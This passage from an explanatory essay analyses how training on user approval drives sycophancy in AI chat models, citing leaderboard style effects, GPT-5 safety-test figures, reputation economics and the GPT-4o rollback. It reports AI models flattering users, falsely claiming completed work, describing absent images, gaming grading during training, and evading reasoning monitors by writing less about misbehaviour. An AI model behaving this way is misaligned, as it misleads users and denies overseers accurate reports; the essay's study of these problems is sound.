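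This shows that style and votes are related, but not that voters prefer style to accuracy. A longer answer may be more complete, so the adjustment may remove some real quality along with the padding. More direct evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found that Arena voters favored agreement even with users' mistaken moral and interpersonal claims.

Meta's Llama 4 shows what a developer can gain from this. In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on the leaderboard, but the version that earned this rank was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one released to the public. The public version ranked far lower when the site tested it. Good and bad models can add headings and friendly phrases about equally easily, so these features don't show which model is better.

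### Changes between model generations

Some measures have improved despite training on approval. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a report on safety tests, compared GPT-5 with the models it replaced. On prompts chosen to provoke sycophancy, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% for the latest GPT-4o to 5.2% for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

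OpenAI also measured deception, such as claiming to have completed work the model had not done. It found deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images. o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

These large improvements came soon after OpenAI learned how users' approval could mislead it. They suggest that a developer can reduce sycophancy by measuring it and training against it. OpenAI said at the launch that reducing sycophancy can lower users' satisfaction, so the incentive described in this section remained. The company accepted that risk to its approval ratings to make the answers more candid.

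OpenAI measured the deception rates for real conversations by having a monitor read the model's reasoning. A rate measured this way can fall either because the model misbehaves less or because it writes less about misbehaving, as Google's run illustrates. The missing-image test does not have this weakness, since a confident description of an absent image is visibly false.

A single test can miss some forms of sycophancy. Earlier tests mostly measured whether models agreed with explicit claims, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-5, endorsed users' actions. A model can flatter a user while rejecting their claim, as when it answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you". All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study does not show how often the models of late 2026 behave this way.

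Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. The tests covered deployed behavior, while the attempts to game grading occurred under the kind of reward that this analysis concerns, so the good test result does not offset them.

### Reputation and repeated use

A company that misleads its customers may lose them, which could discourage misleading answers even when no rater catches them. Suppose a misleading answer that flatters the user gains the company the equivalent of 0.1 extra conversations. Suppose also that one in ten users who discover they were misled leaves, and that each would otherwise have had 50 more conversations. Each discovery then loses the company 5 conversations on average, so misleading answers lose more conversations than they gain once users discover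 more than 2% of them. This threshold is far below the 80% in the coding example because each departing customer would have had so many more conversations.

This loss falls on the company, however, not the model. Training rewards an answer when a rater or user approves it, which may be months before anyone discovers a fault. Unless the developer traces the departure back to the answer and changes the reward, the model's incentive stays the same. OpenAI tried to bring this delayed loss into training with its plan to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily. That works only for users whose later satisfaction reflects how the answer affected them.

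As with ratings given after the consequences, that depends on whether users discover the error. A traveler whose assistant falsely confirmed a flight will find out at the airport, but someone who decides not to apologize after a flattering conversation may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. In the live-chat study, users of the flattering model were more willing to return to it, so the answers that distorted their judgment also improved the model's reputation over that short period. If users discover almost none of these errors, even a 2% threshold will not be met.

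The GPT-4o update shows reputation working under favorable conditions. The flattery was obvious, it appeared in many conversations at once, and users could compare examples in public. Even then, the correction came only after the model had been in use for several days, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Restoring the old version did nothing for anyone who had already acted on bad advice. A subtler bias, or one that affected only a few vulnerable users, might have drawn no public complaints.

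Users can also push a company in the other direction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. A model can be warm without giving false answers, but a developer who sees only that customers are leaving cannot easily tell whether they want the warmth or the false answers.

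Switching to another model helps users only if a better one is available. The leading companies' models that Cheng and colleagues compared were all trained in the same few ways, and on average they endorsed users far more than people did. The researchers doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, and propose that regulators require sycophancy tests before a model is released. Such tests would take effect before a model could gain a bad reputation, and would not depend on users noticing a problem.

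They also suggest in the preprint that people may like flattery less once they recognize it, much as they stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. The reaction to GPT-4o is consistent with this. In their later experiment, a label saying that the advice came from an AI did not have the same effect, so a useful warning would probably have to identify the flattery itself.

Finally, reputation depends on the sender staying the same. The Siberian jays described earlier could discount a neighbor's warnings because they recognized the caller. ChatGPT's users had less information about whether the model had changed. OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o under the same name in less than a year, and it did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.
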